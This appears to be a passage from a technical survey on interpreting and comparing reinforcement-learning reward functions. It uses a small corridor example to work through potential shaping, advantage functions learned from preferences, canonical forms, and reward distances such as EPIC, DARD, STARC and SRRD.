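Jenner and Gleave didn't apply their method to the corridor. The calculations below are new, and short enough to check by hand. Let x be the potential at Start and y the potential at Door. Every shaped version of T then has these four rewards:

| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Start → Door (advance) | 0.9y − x |
| Start → Start (wait) | −0.1x |
| Door → Goal (advance) | 1 − y |
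| Door → Door (wait) | −0.1y |

Setting both potentials to 0 gives T, and setting x to 0 and y to −10 gives A. The absolute rewards add up to 21 for A and 1 for T, so T correctly gets the lower sparsity cost.

But T doesn't have the lowest total in the class. For any y between 0 and 1, the best choice of x is 0.9y, which makes the total 1 − 0.81y. This falls to 0.19 at y = 1 and rises for larger y. The reward with the lowest total therefore gives 0 for both advances, −0.09 for waiting at Start and −0.1 for waiting at Door. The same reward also minimizes the logarithmic version of the cost function.

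This is the same shaped reward that makes T easier to learn. It is the advantage function, which gives how much worse each action is than the best one. It contains two small penalties for delay and nothing about Goal. A viewer might reasonably conclude that the designer wants the agent to keep moving and doesn't care where it goes.

T has one nonzero reward, the advantage function has two, and A has three, so minimizing the number of nonzero rewards would select T. Jenner and Gleave minimized total size instead to make the search possible, and this changes which reward is selected here.

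Minimizing the smoothness cost gives the state-based version of T, which assigns a reward of −1/9 to every step. Consecutive rewards never differ, so the cost is 0.

| Cost | Enter Door | Wait at Start | Leave Door | Wait at Door | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nonzero rewards | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Wants to reach Goal |
| Total size | 0 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.1 | Dislikes waiting |
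| Change between steps | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 | Pays for every step |

All three rewards rank every policy in the same order, so the agent's behavior in this corridor can't show which reading is right. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same ambiguity with an agent that moves from one place to another, which may mean that it likes the new place or dislikes the old one. They add that researchers generally don't agree on how to choose one reward from those that fit the behavior.

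The size of the environment also affects the result. Suppose the agent can step back as well as wait, and that stepping back at the far end leaves it in place. With four states before Goal, the penalties in the advantage function add up to 0.93, still a lower total than T's. With five states they add up to 1.13, and T has the lowest total in the class. Adding one room to the corridor would therefore change the display from penalties for delay to a reward for arriving. This is probably why the sparsity cost recovered the goal square in the 10-by-10 grid, where an agent can waste time in hundreds of ways.

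The choice of which steps the cost covers also matters. In mountain car, it covered only the kind of steps shown in the chart, which came from an expert's drives. If the cost in the corridor covered only an expert's walk to Goal, the advantage function would reduce it to zero, and the chart would be a flat line. The same potentials would also produce a flat line for B, although an agent trained on B never leaves Door, so a viewer comparing the charts could not notice the fault. Restricting the potential to simple functions makes this less likely, but including steps that the expert avoids is safer.

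### When people teach the advantage

An advantage function can appear on the screen even without preprocessing. Most programs that learn from preferences assume that people compare two fragments of behavior by adding up the rewards inside each one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, ask what happens if people judge by regret instead. For a fragment without randomness or discounting,

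regret = V*(first state) − [sum of rewards + V*(last state)],

where V* is the return an optimal agent would get from that state onward. It measures how much return the agent lost by behaving as it did.

In one of their examples, every step has a reward of −1, so both two-step fragments have a total reward of −2. One follows an optimal route and has a regret of 0, while the other has a regret of 4. Someone who adds up rewards would choose each fragment half the time, but someone who judges by regret would usually prefer the optimal route. Knox and several of the same colleagues found in an earlier study that regret explained a set of real human preferences better than summed reward did. They don't claim that regret describes everyone's preferences.

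A fragment's regret is the negative of the sum of its steps' advantages. If people judge fragments by regret but the program assumes they judge by total reward, the program will learn advantages and store them as rewards. In the corridor, a person who judges by regret and wants the agent to reach Goal would teach the program rewards of −0.09 and −0.1 for waiting and 0 for everything else. An engineer who opened the file would see penalties for waiting but no reward for reaching Goal.

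Knox and colleagues show that this mistake does little damage if the program learns the advantages exactly. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and no action has a higher one, so an agent earns the highest possible total by always taking the best action. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true reward. They also stay the same at any discount factor, so this reward doesn't fail at 0.95 as A does. But someone who wanted a more patient agent couldn't get one by raising the discount factor, because the optimal policy would still be whichever was best when the person gave the preferences.

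Inexact learning can cause serious problems. Programs usually compare fragments of equal length, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change their predictions. Suppose the learned advantages in the corridor are 0.2 too high. Leaving Door then gives 0.2 and waiting there gives 0.1. The agent stays because waiting forever is worth 10 × 0.1 = 1, though a viewer would probably expect it to leave because leaving has the larger number.

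Knox and colleagues tested for this problem in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. They compared agents trained on the learned function as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest learned value. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers used the most rewarding loop, a course of behavior that ends where it began, to predict correctly which agent would do better. If that loop's total reward is positive, the trained agent circles forever. If every loop's total is negative, the trained agent ends the episode, even when the true reward favors continuing.

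Extending the fragments past the end of the episode with steps that always give 0 partly fixes this, because it helps determine the constant. In 30 grids, this moved the highest value in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. A display of a reward learned from preferences could therefore usefully include the total reward for the most rewarding loop.

### Mixing goals with beliefs

An advantage also depends on how a person thinks the world works. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, close to the treasure. If the person judges by advantage, a program that assumes they judge by summed rewards will learn a high reward for moving left at the left edge. A robot trained on that reward will push against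 the wall. A viewer would see an absurd goal, although the person's goal was sensible and only their belief was wrong.

The same thing can happen if the world changes after training. Suppose someone swaps the controls at Start, so that "wait" now moves the agent to Door and "advance" leaves it where it is. A learned advantage attached to the controls still gives 0 for "advance" and −0.09 for "wait," so the agent presses "advance" forever. The preprocessed version of T instead attaches the −0.09 to staying at Start, whichever control causes it, so an agent trained on it would learn to press "wait."

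Marklund and Van Roy propose a model that keeps goals and beliefs separate. It scores a fragment by its bootstrapped return, the sum of its rewards plus the person's own estimate of what will follow the last state. The program learns the rewards and the estimates as separate functions. They tested it with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One of them believed the robot could pass through the outer walls. After about 15,000 comparisons each, the program had learned nearly the same reward from both, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both fragments in a pair ended in the same state, because the estimates then canceled out.

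Someone viewing such a model could compare the two functions and correct a false belief without rejecting the goal. However, the simulated people followed the model perfectly. Marklund and Van Roy show that their model can't recover the goal either if real people judge by advantage and have false beliefs.

### Choosing a reference

Instead of searching for a readable reward, an analyst can choose one with a fixed rule. Researchers who measure distances between rewards do this with a canonical form, which only has to be identical for all equivalent rewards. Econometricians usually set the reward of one action to 0 in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalizes their rule to

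Σₐ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s).

Here μ is a reference policy, g is a number that the analyst chooses for each state, and the sum is the average reward under μ. If μ always takes the same action, this is the econometricians' rule. If μ takes every action equally often and g is 0, the rewards in each state average 0.

The reference can also come from data. A hospital might have records of how patients fared under standard care that don't include which treatment each patient received. The average outcome for each kind of patient then provides g. In a simulation with 20 actions, combining 5,000 such records with the demonstrations cut the squared error of the learned reward from 0.44 to 0.21.

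The method first estimates the demonstrator's policy π. It then treats log π(a | s) − g(s) as a reward and calculates Q(s, a), the value of each action if the agent follows μ afterward. The learned reward is

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (average of Q(s, ·) under μ) + g(s).

When g is 0, this is each action's advantage over the reference policy. In the corridor, using waiting as the reference gives T. Using advancing gives waiting a reward of −0.09 at Start and −0.1 at Door. Weighting both actions equally gives advancing 0.074 and waiting −0.074 at Start, and 0.091 and −0.091 at Door. The 2025 paper proves that differences in value between policies are the same for every reference, as long as the transition probabilities and discount factor don't change. But how a person interprets each number depends on the reference, so a display should name it, as in "−0.1 compared with advancing."

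This suggests a useful display that none of these papers tested. The designer could take the intended behavior as the reference. A positive number would then mark a step that beats the intended one, assuming the agent behaves as intended afterward. Applied to the corridor, with advancing as the intended behavior, the method gives these numbers:

| Learned reward | Enter Door | Wait at Start | Leave Door | Wait at Door |
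|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.1 |
| B | 0 | −0.09 | 0 | +0.05 |
| T with a bonus of 0.05 for waiting at Door | 0 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.05 |
| C | 0 | −0.09 | 0 | −3.1 |

The false alarm about A disappears, since its row is the same as T's would be. B has the only positive number in the table, at the step where its agent gets stuck. That number changes sign when the bonus for waiting passes 0.1, the same point at which the agent's behavior changes. If no number is positive, the intended behavior is optimal, by the same argument Knox and colleagues use for advantages.

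A viewer would have to read only the sign and ignore the size, because the 0.05 in B corresponds to a loss of 0.9 in true return. The designer would also have to specify the intended behavior in every state and calculate its value. That is easy in a corridor, but for a complicated task the designer may not know the best behavior in advance. The method suits cases where someone can at least describe acceptable behavior, such as a demonstrator's own policy.

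### Averaging all the rewards that fit

In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli use the average of the rewards that fit the observed behavior, which they call the centroid, to choose how an agent should act in a new environment when no more information is available. They don't aim to explain a reward to people.

The set of rewards that fit has no limits, so an average needs some boundary. The usual choice is to keep every reward between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this favors some policies over others, because a reward drawn at random from that range is more likely to make them optimal. They instead limit the values of states and the advantages of actions, which treats all policies equally. The average then has a simple formula for each type of demonstrator:

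| Demonstrator | Average reward, after rescaling |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for the demonstrated action, 0 for any other action in the same state |
| Maximum-entropy | Logarithm of the action's probability |
| Boltzmann-rational | Logarithm of the action's probability divided by that of the likeliest action |

The formula for a maximum-entropy demonstrator gives the reward made of logarithms, which only restates the policy. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the average is again the advantage function, multiplied by β. Any reward equals its advantages plus shaping by the state values. Under the new limits, those values are positive as often as negative, so the shaping averages to zero.

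With an optimal demonstrator in the corridor, the average reward is 1 for each advance and 0 for each wait, so a viewer would think that reaching Door matters as much as reaching Goal. This reward has the same optimal policy as T but isn't a shaped version of it. For example, compare waiting once at Start and then walking to Goal with walking to Door, waiting there twice and then continuing to Goal. The first path has a higher return than the second under T (0.81 versus 0.73) but a slightly lower one under the average reward (1.71 versus 1.73).

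Lazzati and Metelli also ran simulations on a grid where the controls worked backward in the new environment. Agents trained on the average reward tended to repeat the demonstrated actions wherever they could. That may be a reasonable way to act with no other information, but a viewer could learn as much by watching the demonstrations. For an optimal demonstrator, their program also gives every action in an unvisited state a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions. With five actions, each gets 0.2, which a viewer could easily mistake for a mild preference even though there are no data for those states.

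### Building simplicity into learning

Some methods are designed to learn a readable reward from the start. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups preprocessing with methods that design sparse rewards and with a method by Bewley and Lécué that learns a reward from preferences as a tree of yes-or-no tests. For a given state and action, a viewer follows the answers down the tree to a single number.

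*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write the reward as computer code, then improves the code by evolutionary search until it explains an expert's demonstrations. People can read and check this code much more easily than the weights of a neural network. But A would also be very short as a program, and the line that subtracts 9 for entering Door would be just as alarming as the number in the table.

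Shehab and colleagues study rewards that can change over time and look for the one with the fewest changes. Their program works backward from the last step, extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain the behavior in it. They prove that this always finds the fewest possible changes. In a test on a 5-by-5 grid, the true reward changed five times in 50 steps. The program found all five changes from 8 million recorded episodes, but only 3.5 on average from 1 million and 1.1 from 200,000.

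They regard a simpler explanation as appropriate when data are scarce. But a viewer could then miss changes in the person's goal, because a reward that changes once looks the same whether the goal changed once or changed five times and the program had too few data to detect the other four changes. A display should therefore give the amount of data along with the number of changes.

### Showing several forms together

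Jenner and Gleave don't expect any single cost function to capture readability. A sparse reward is often easy to understand, but so is a reward that takes one value in one region and another value everywhere else. They also point out that the best cost function depends on the display, since a saliency map might need a reward that uses few inputs. They suggest finding the lowest-cost reward under each of several cost functions and letting the user choose among them. If the costs are on comparable scales, the display can list the lowest-cost rewards first.

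In the corridor, a viewer would see the same reward in three forms, as a reward of 1 for reaching Goal, as two small penalties for waiting, and as a penalty of 0.11 for every step. A label explaining that all three rank policies identically would make the viewer less likely to treat any one of them as the agent's real motive. Seeing several forms would help even more with B, because its original form looks almost the same as T. The equivalent reward with the smallest total size gives 0 for both advances, −0.09 for waiting at Start and +0.05 for waiting at Door, so its only positive reward is for waiting at Door.

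Letting people choose is riskier. A viewer who expects the agent to want Goal will probably prefer the original form of B, with its large reward for leaving and small bonus for waiting. Counting nonzero rewards wouldn't discourage this choice, because that form has only two and no equivalent reward has fewer. Having three forms also triples the numbers to read, and Sanneman and Shah found that giving people more information about a reward increased their workload. It would probably still be better to show every form by default and highlight any step that has a positive reward in one form and a negative or zero reward in another.

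## Measuring only the differences that can change behavior

Someone who has two rewards, perhaps because two learning programs inferred them from the same demonstrations, needs to know how much they differ. Subtracting one table from the other gives a misleading answer. If we treat each reward as a list of four numbers, the straight-line distance from T is 13.5 for A and only 0.15 for B. Yet A's agent behaves exactly like T's, while B's agent never reaches Goal.

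Since 2020, researchers have proposed several better distances, all computed in the same three steps. The first step maps each reward to a canonical form, so that equivalent rewards become identical. The second divides the result by its size, so that T and 100T count as the same. The third measures the distance between the resulting rewards.

### The recipe in the corridor

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, give a canonical form that needs only some fixed policy π. (STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison.) If V(s) is the expected return from state s under that policy, the form is

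c(R)(s, a) = expected value of [R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)].

This is potential shaping with V as the potential, followed by an average over next states. If someone has already shaped R with a potential Φ, V(s) is lower by Φ(s) in every state, so the two changes cancel. The average removes successor redistribution.

If π always advances, the formula gives the same numbers as the display suggested in the previous section. T and A both become 0 for each advance, −0.09 for waiting at Start and −0.1 for waiting at Door. B differs only for waiting at Door, where it is +0.05.

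The size of a form is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is 0.135 for T and A and 0.103 for B. Dividing each form by its size gives the two waits values of −0.67 and −0.74 under T, and −0.87 and 0.49 under B. The distance from T is now 0 for A and 1.25 for B. The maximum possible distance is 2, for rewards with exactly opposite preferences.

Advancing always has the value 0 here, so two numbers describe each reward, and dividing by size leaves only their direction. The directions of T and B are 77 degrees apart. The choice of π makes little difference in this case. With a policy that advances and waits equally often, B's distance is 1.27.

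C, which is T with a penalty of 3 for waiting at Door, is 0.69 from T. It has the same optimal policy as T, but Skalse and colleagues designed these distances to be zero only when two rewards rank all policies identically, and C ranks some policies differently from T. Skalse and Abate use a version of the same distance, on a 0-to-1 scale, for their results on wrong assumptions. They take the canonical form with the smallest sum of squares and halve the final number, which puts B at 0.63.

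### EPIC: a distance for any environment

The first distance of this kind was EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, developed as an alternative to training an agent on each reward. Its canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over a random action A and two random states S and S′, drawn independently. (The letter A stands for an action only in these formulas.)

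Let m(s) be the average reward for a step from s to a random state. Then C(R) equals R + γm(s′) − m(s) minus a constant. The two m terms shape R with m as the potential. If earlier shaping added 10 to every step out of Door, it also raised m(Door) by 10, apart from a constant shared by all states, so subtracting m(Door) removes the 10.

EPIC then compares the two canonical forms over a chosen set of steps, the coverage distribution. If ρ is the correlation between them, the distance is

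D = √[(1 − ρ) / 2],

which runs from 0 for perfectly correlated rewards to 1 for opposite ones. Correlation ignores scale, so there is no need for a separate division.

The formula depends on the environment only through its states, actions and discount factor. Gleave and colleagues illustrate the benefit on a 3-by-3 grid. Two of their rewards look quite different but are equivalent, so their distance is 0. Another two have the same optimal policy on a firm floor but a distance of 0.27. If the floor is slippery, the best route under one of them moves up a row and accepts a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of slipping into a "cliff" worth −4. Training agents only on the firm floor would not have revealed this difference.

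Gleave and colleagues also proved a limit on regret. If an agent follows the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the reference reward R, it loses at most

16K × (size of R) × D / (1 − γ).

K is small when the coverage distribution often includes the steps that the two policies take, and large when it rarely includes some of them. The guarantee holds even in untested environments, but it is loose. At a discount factor of 0.9, 16/(1 − γ) is already 160, so it is of little use unless D is tiny.

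The main experiment better showed what EPIC can do in practice. An agent had to steer around a wall to reach a goal, and the wall was in a different place in a second version of the maze. Four programs each learned a reward from simulated data in the first maze. The team also wrote a fifth reward, Mirage, to defeat EPIC. Mirage equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward for steps taken by a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two. It then gives the true return of agents trained on that reward.

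| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return, first maze | Return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to true reward values | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
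| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance cleanly separates the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, whichever steps it uses, but it doesn't predict finer differences. In the second maze, agents trained on the preference-based reward did better than agents trained on the true reward, so a small part of the result depends on training.

A viewer could miss a serious fault in Mirage by measuring the distance only on expert data. The expert never goes near the false goal, so the distance rounds to zero, although an agent trained on Mirage does about as badly as any in the table. In the mixture, the expert leads the agent around the wall and random actions then take it to places the expert avoids, so the distance reveals the fault. Gleave and colleagues point out that watching a trained agent has the same weakness, because a test of this kind can't judge a reward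 on steps it doesn't cover.

### Steps that cannot happen

EPIC's averages include every pair of states, even pairs with no possible step between them. In the corridor, five of the nine pairs, such as a jump from Start to Goal, never occur. This causes no trouble when the reward is a hand-written formula, but a neural network outputs some number for the jump even though it was never trained on one.

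Suppose a network has learned T perfectly on the four real steps but outputs −30 for the impossible jump from Start to Goal and 0 for the other impossible steps. If EPIC averages over all three states and measures the correlation on the four real steps, the network's distance from T is 0.65. If B is 0 on every impossible step, its distance from T is only 0.11. EPIC therefore ranks B as closer to T, which is backward, because B leaves the agent at Door forever while the network's reward is harmless in this corridor.

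Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. They replaced the random states with ones that a model of the environment predicts. The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, uses

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ a state that can follow s′. The last step, a correlation, is the same as in EPIC.

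They tested both distances in two simulations. In one, an agent crosses a space full of bouncing balls, and in the other, a robot arm reaches for a target. One reward gave correct values for possible steps and random noise for impossible ones. The distances below use steps from a random policy.

| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Arm: EPIC | Arm: DARD | Arm: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
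| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Correct on possible steps only | 0.64 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.53 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Fitted to shaped reward values | 0.69 | 0.03 | 12.0 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 82.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.70 | 0.11 | 10.8 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 32.8 |

For the arm, EPIC wrongly rates the preference-based reward slightly better than the fitted one, while DARD ranks them correctly. But DARD's distance rises only from 0.050 to 0.064 while the return falls from 82 to 33, so a viewer is unlikely to take the increase as a warning. Impossible steps seem to cause EPIC's errors. When Wulfe and colleagues also trained the fitted network on such steps, its EPIC distance in the balls simulation fell from 0.69 to 0.01.

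DARD can still include impossible steps, because its last term uses the step from S′ to S″, and S″ is drawn from the states that follow s′, not S′. When s is Start and s′ is Door, S′ can be Start while S″ is Goal, so the term includes the jump from Start to Goal. Wulfe and colleagues found that small errors like this did little harm. A more practical limit is that DARD compares a step with its neighbors, so it picks up mostly noise where all nearby steps have almost the same reward. This is common in robotics, where each step is short and the reward is often a smooth function of the distance to a target.

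### Soundness and completeness

A distance is useful for checking a reward only if small numbers reliably mean little harm. Skalse and colleagues turned this into two requirements. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the reference reward R₁. A distance d is sound if some constant U exists such that, whenever the other reward R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

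The left side is the return lost if training on R₂ moves the agent from π₁ to π₂. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible returns, so the formula measures the loss as a share of that gap. The formula covers all pairs of policies, including the imperfect policies that training often produces.

A distance is complete if the reverse also holds, so that for some positive constant L, some such pair of policies always loses at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). An unsound distance can be small when the loss is large (a miss), and an incomplete one can be large when there is no loss at all (a false alarm).

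Every STARC distance is both sound and complete. For soundness, suppose no entry of the two normalized rewards differs by more than δ. Then any policy's return differs by at most δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ/(1 − γ) between them. If R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then π₁'s return under R₁ can exceed π₂'s by at most 2δ/(1 − γ), because each policy's return can differ by δ/(1 − γ). For completeness, if the normalized rewards point in different directions, there are always two policies with equal returns under R₂ but different returns under R₁.

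In the corridor, the same argument limits the loss to about 3δ times the range of T's returns. Adding a bonus of 0.05 to T for waiting at Door leaves the best policy unchanged. The altered reward's distance from T is 0.33 and δ is 0.26, so the limit is 77 percent of the range, while the true worst case is 50 percent. The worst case occurs because the altered reward gives the same return, 0.45, to an agent that walks to Door and stays there and to one that lingers at Start and reaches Goal late. Once δ passes a third, the limit exceeds 100 percent and rules nothing out. The designer of a display therefore has to work out the constant for the environment in question, because a guarantee that one exists is not enough.

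### Why no EPIC-like distance is sound

EPIC removes differences due to shaping and scale, but not those due to successor redistribution. Skalse and colleagues proved that any distance that fails to remove successor redistribution is unsound. Their proof takes two rewards that rank policies in opposite orders, shrinks both, and adds the same large redistribution to each.

A coin toss is enough to see how it works. An agent chooses left or right, and then a fair coin ends the episode. The first reward gives 1 for choosing left, and the second gives 1 for choosing right. Now add 100 to both rewards for heads and subtract 100 for tails:

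| Outcome | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, heads | 101 | 100 |
| Left, tails | −99 | −100 |
| Right, heads | 100 | 101 |
| Right, tails | −100 | −99 |

The agent can't influence the coin, so left still earns 1 more than right under the first reward, and right earns 1 more than left under the second. But the columns are almost perfectly correlated, so their EPIC distance over these four outcomes is 0.005. With 10,000 in place of 100, it would be 0.00005. A viewer would conclude that the rewards were nearly the same. STARC averages over the coin first. The resulting rewards are exact opposites, so the distance between them is the maximum.

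This doesn't contradict EPIC's bound on regret, which multiplies the distance by the size of the reward. Here the size is about 100, so a loss of 1 looks small, even though 1 is the most the agent could gain by choosing well. Skalse and colleagues argue for comparing the loss with the available range instead. That seems right for anyone who wants to know whether an agent will do its job.

EPIC isn't complete either. Suppose a reward is zero everywhere except for one action in one state, where it gives 1 if the agent stays in that state and 0.01 if it moves to another. A second reward swaps the two numbers. Because both numbers are positive, both rewards rank policies by how much they take that action there, with later uses counting for less. The rankings are therefore identical in any environment, but the EPIC distance between the rewards is above zero.

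Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance could be complete for all environments. In a world where actions have no effect, every policy earns the same return, so regret is always zero, however different the rewards are. STARC is complete because it applies to one environment at a time. DARD also uses the environment, but Skalse and colleagues found that the DARD distance between two rewards can be above zero when they differ only on impossible steps. They add that nobody has proved a limit on regret for DARD.

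An experiment tested the theory in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions, comparing 223 ways of measuring distance on 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the matching STARC distance. Summing absolute differences instead of squared ones raised STARC's figure to 0.873. The choice of second and third steps can matter much more. With one combination, EPIC's canonical form had a correlation of only 0.052. The experiment calculated regret from optimal policies alone, so the results don't directly check the guarantee about imperfect ones.

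### When most steps are missing

All three distances work best when someone can compute the reward for any step. Sometimes only a list of recorded steps and their rewards is available, and most steps are missing from it. A 10-by-10 grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time makes fewer than 400 different steps.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show what this does to EPIC. They took a reward of 1 for every step among eight states, shaped it at random 1,000 times, and computed the canonical form of one step's reward each time. The result should always be the same. It was when the data included every step, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the steps missing and 7.36 with 77 percent missing. With steps missing, EPIC's averages no longer cover the same states, so part of the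 shaping remains.

Their own distance, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds four terms to the canonical form. These use states one step later in the data to cancel the shaping that the first terms leave. In theory, the relative error from leftover shaping is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward. This error is the leftover shaping divided by Z times the number of terms in the formula. SRRD has eight terms and the others have four, which lowers SRRD's relative error even if the same amount of shaping remains.

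The experiments are more convincing. On a 20-by-20 grid, the SRRD distance between equivalent rewards came close to zero with far fewer recorded steps than the other distances needed. Nyanhongo and colleagues then used the distances to identify agents, by computing rewards from each agent's recorded behavior and labeling each new reward by its nearest neighbors. Across 28 combinations of task and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. The gains were often modest. For one set of rewards from the video game StarCraft II, accuracy was 74.8 percent with SRRD and 72.3 percent with a plain correlation that ignored shaping.

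They left STARC out of the comparison because it takes too much computation. Its usual canonical form needs the value of a policy in every state under each reward, and computing those values can take about as much work as the training that a distance is meant to avoid. This objection is weak for a small or well-simulated environment, but it matters when only a list of steps is available.

### From a distance to a display

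For a person checking B, the canonical forms are more useful than the number 1.25. A display can show the forms of T and B side by side and highlight the only entry that differs, the one for waiting at Door, which has opposite signs in the two forms.

Not every canonical form makes the change visible. In EPIC's form, with the same averages as before, waiting at Door is −0.13 under T and −0.003 under B, while leaving is 0.57 under T and 0.50 under B. Both signs stay the same, and leaving still has the higher number. EPIC's potential is an average of single rewards, so unlike a form based on the value of a policy, it doesn't account for the agent collecting the 0.15 again and again. None of the four papers showed canonical forms to people, so whether viewers would read the signs correctly is unknown.

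A reward closer to T can even produce worse behavior than one farther away. Adding a penalty of 10 for waiting at Start gives a reward at distance 0.80 from T, and its agent still goes straight to Goal. Adding a bonus of 0.095 for waiting at Start instead gives a reward at distance 0.76, but its agent stays at Start forever, because waiting is worth 0.95 and advancing 0.9. The larger distance reflects a real difference from T, since the reward with the penalty ranks an agent that hurries to Door and stops there above one that waits once and then reaches Goal. That difference matters only if training might end with such a policy, and the viewer can't learn from a single number whether it might.

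Distances also depend on the environment used to calculate them. The distance from A to T is 0 at a discount factor of 0.9, but 1.79 at 0.95, where A's agent stays at Door. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the environment where the agent will run, and note that samples from it are enough. EPIC requires choosing a discount factor but not transition probabilities. Because it ignores the transition probabilities, it has the problems of impossible steps and redistribution.

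Estimating distances from samples also adds noise. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy, although the exact distance is 0. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The three rewards were in the right order, but a viewer who saw only the 0.90 would probably reject a perfect reward. A display could guard against this by including the estimate for a shaped copy of the reference, which shows how large a distance noise alone can produce.

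The biggest obstacle is that every example here measures distance from the true reward T, and someone who had T wouldn't need to learn a reward. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest carefully training one stand-in on a large set of human data. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, any reward within 0.1 of the stand-in is within 0.15 of the true reward. But nobody can measure the stand-in's distance from the true reward without some access to the true reward.

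They also suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest group of similar ones. This is reasonable if the methods make different mistakes, but if they share a wrong assumption about the demonstrator, they could all produce the same wrong reward. A disagreement is still informative, because at least one of the two rewards must be wrong, and their canonical forms show which steps to check. A person can also supply the missing reference directly by ranking examples of behavior. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* is based on such rankings.

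## Showing how the reward ranks whole courses of behavior

A display can also leave out the reward's numbers and list courses of behavior in order of their returns. The viewer then only has to check whether the better courses rank above the worse ones. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found that even experts tend to design rewards by weighing each state and action separately. This leads to mistakes because a learning program maximizes the sum of the rewards. When a display ranks whole courses, the viewer doesn't have to add up the rewards because a computer has already done so.

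Four courses from Start are enough to show the difference in the corridor:

| Course from Start | T | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance twice | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wait once, then advance twice | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Never leave Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advance, then wait at Door forever | 0 | 0 | 1.35 | −27 |

A, the shaped version of T, ranks the courses in the same order as T, so the ranking doesn't show A's alarming values of −9 and 11. B, which gives 0.15 for each wait at Door, ranks a course that never reaches Goal first. C, which penalizes waiting at Door by 3, still ranks the right course first, but it ranks walking to Door and stopping there below never leaving Start.

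### When shaping leaves the order alone

Potential shaping subtracts a state's potential from the return of every course of behavior that starts there, and positive scaling multiplies all those returns by the same number, so neither changes their order.

If the starting state or the agent's behavior is random, the display has to compare averages over many courses. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proves that every possible shaping preserves the order of two such averages if and only if both have the same distribution of starting states. Shaping changes the gap between them as follows:

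new gap = old gap − (average Φ at the starts of the first − average Φ at the starts of the second).

The bracket is zero if the distributions are the same, but if they differ, some choice of Φ makes it larger than the old gap and reverses the order.

Suppose a display compares an agent that walks from Start to Goal with one that begins at Door and waits there forever. Their returns are 0.9 and 0 under T, but 0.9 and 10 under A, so the gap changes from 0.9 to −9.1. A viewer would object that A rewards standing still more than reaching Goal. The display causes this false alarm by comparing behavior from different starting points, which the agent never gets to choose.

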